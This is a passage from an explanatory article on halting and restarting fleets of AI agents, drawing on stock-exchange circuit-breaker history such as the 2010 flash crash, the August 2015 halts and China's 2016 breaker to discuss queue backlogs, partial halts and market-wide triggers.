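A careful restart creates a long queue. If each task takes ten minutes, the 1,000 instances normally complete 6,000 an hour. A two-hour halt leaves 12,000 tasks waiting. Suppose the shop then runs one of its ten cells for an hour and five cells for two hours before restarting the rest. If tasks keep arriving at the usual rate, the queue grows to 23,400. With a fifth more instances than normal, the shop can shrink the queue by 1,200 tasks an hour, so clearing it takes another 19 and a half hours.

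Some of the waiting tasks will be out of date by then. A customer may have cancelled an order, or a supplier may have raised a price. The operator can discard tasks that no longer matter and have the agents recheck the facts before acting on the rest. The operator can also shorten the restart when the cause is well understood, because a long trial is most useful when it's unclear whether the repair worked.

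### What trading halts have shown

Stock exchanges began halting automated traders long before anyone ran fleets of AI agents. Trading programs belong to different firms, but many react to the same prices in similar ways, so they can all start selling at once.

#### Short pauses

On 6 May 2010, US share indices were already down more than 4 per cent when they fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. During this "flash crash", the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused trading in its main share-index future for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price soon began to recover. Many individual shares had no comparable protection, and some briefly traded for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

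US regulators then introduced trading pauses for individual securities. Under the current rules, if a security's price stays at the edge of its permitted range for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for at least five minutes.

There were 1,278 of these pauses on 24 August 2015. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, or about three each. Most of these products are funds that hold a basket of shares and trade as a single share. Safeguards had delayed trading on the New York Stock Exchange in nearly half of the shares that such funds held. Without prices for those shares, traders could not easily judge what the funds were worth, and fund prices fell sharply.

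Missing prices don't explain all of the volatility. A large fund of Nasdaq companies was also extremely volatile, although all the Nasdaq shares opened on time, and 80 per cent of exchange-traded products had no halts. But the SEC's study concluded that opening procedures and trading rules had worsened the volatility, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*.

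Market participants also criticised how trading resumed. One, quoted in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*, said five-minute halts were sometimes too short for underlying markets to settle, so some securities quickly halted again. In SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*, Eric Noll of the brokerage Convergex argued that halts had failed to bring stability because market makers, the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell, often stayed out of the reopening auctions.

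An operator can create the same problem by halting only some of its agents. If it stops the agents that update prices but not the ones that buy stock, the buying agents may keep using old prices. It should stop both, or make the buying agents reject any price more than a few minutes old. The repeated halts are also a reason to restart agents when they meet a condition rather than after a fixed time.

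NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* proposed a market-wide breaker that would trip when enough single securities had halted. A fleet of agents could similarly be halted when, say, the breakers in three of ten cells trip within the same ten minutes. If each breaker has a 0.11 per cent chance of tripping falsely in that time, as in the earlier example with a threshold of eight events, three would do so together about once in 120 years. This assumes the false trips are independent, which they wouldn't be during a busy holiday.

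#### Market-wide halts

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016. If the main share index moved by 5 per cent, trading paused for 15 minutes, and if it moved by 7 per cent, the market closed for the day. On both 4 January and 7 January, the index fell by 5 per cent, trading paused, and the fall reached 7 per cent within minutes of reopening. Trading on 7 January lasted less than half an hour, and the authorities suspended the scheme that evening, after four days of use.

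One likely reason is the *magnet effect*. After the first pause, investors knew that a further fall of two percentage points would stop them from selling until the next day, so they had a reason to sell immediately. Hui Chen and colleagues modeled this mathematically in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024 and found that a breaker can lower prices, increase volatility and make the market more likely to reach the threshold.

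The US market-wide breaker has a better record. It pauses trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls by 7 per cent, and again at 13 per cent. It tripped on four days in March 2020, and the fall did not reach 13 per cent on any of them. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the pauses had calmed the market and found no significant magnet effect. The exchanges were judging their own system, and nobody can know what would have happened without it. Still, the wider gap between the two US thresholds probably gave investors less reason to rush to sell.

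#### Where the comparison fails

The magnet effect is less likely among agents in a fleet because they usually gain nothing by acting before a halt, but the people they deal with may gain a great deal. If a shop announces that it will suspend refunds at noon because its agents are paying too much, many customers will claim before noon. The shop should stop refunds first and explain afterwards.

A market can also recover during a pause because people use the time to reconsider what shares are worth. A pause alone will not remove a flaw that agents share. But before restarting them, their operator can change their instructions, block whatever triggers the flaw or switch to another model, while an exchange cannot rewrite trading firms' programs.

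Exchanges can cancel trades afterwards, as they did in 2010, but a shop whose agents have sent payments and orders to other companies has to ask each company to reverse the transaction, and some will refuse.
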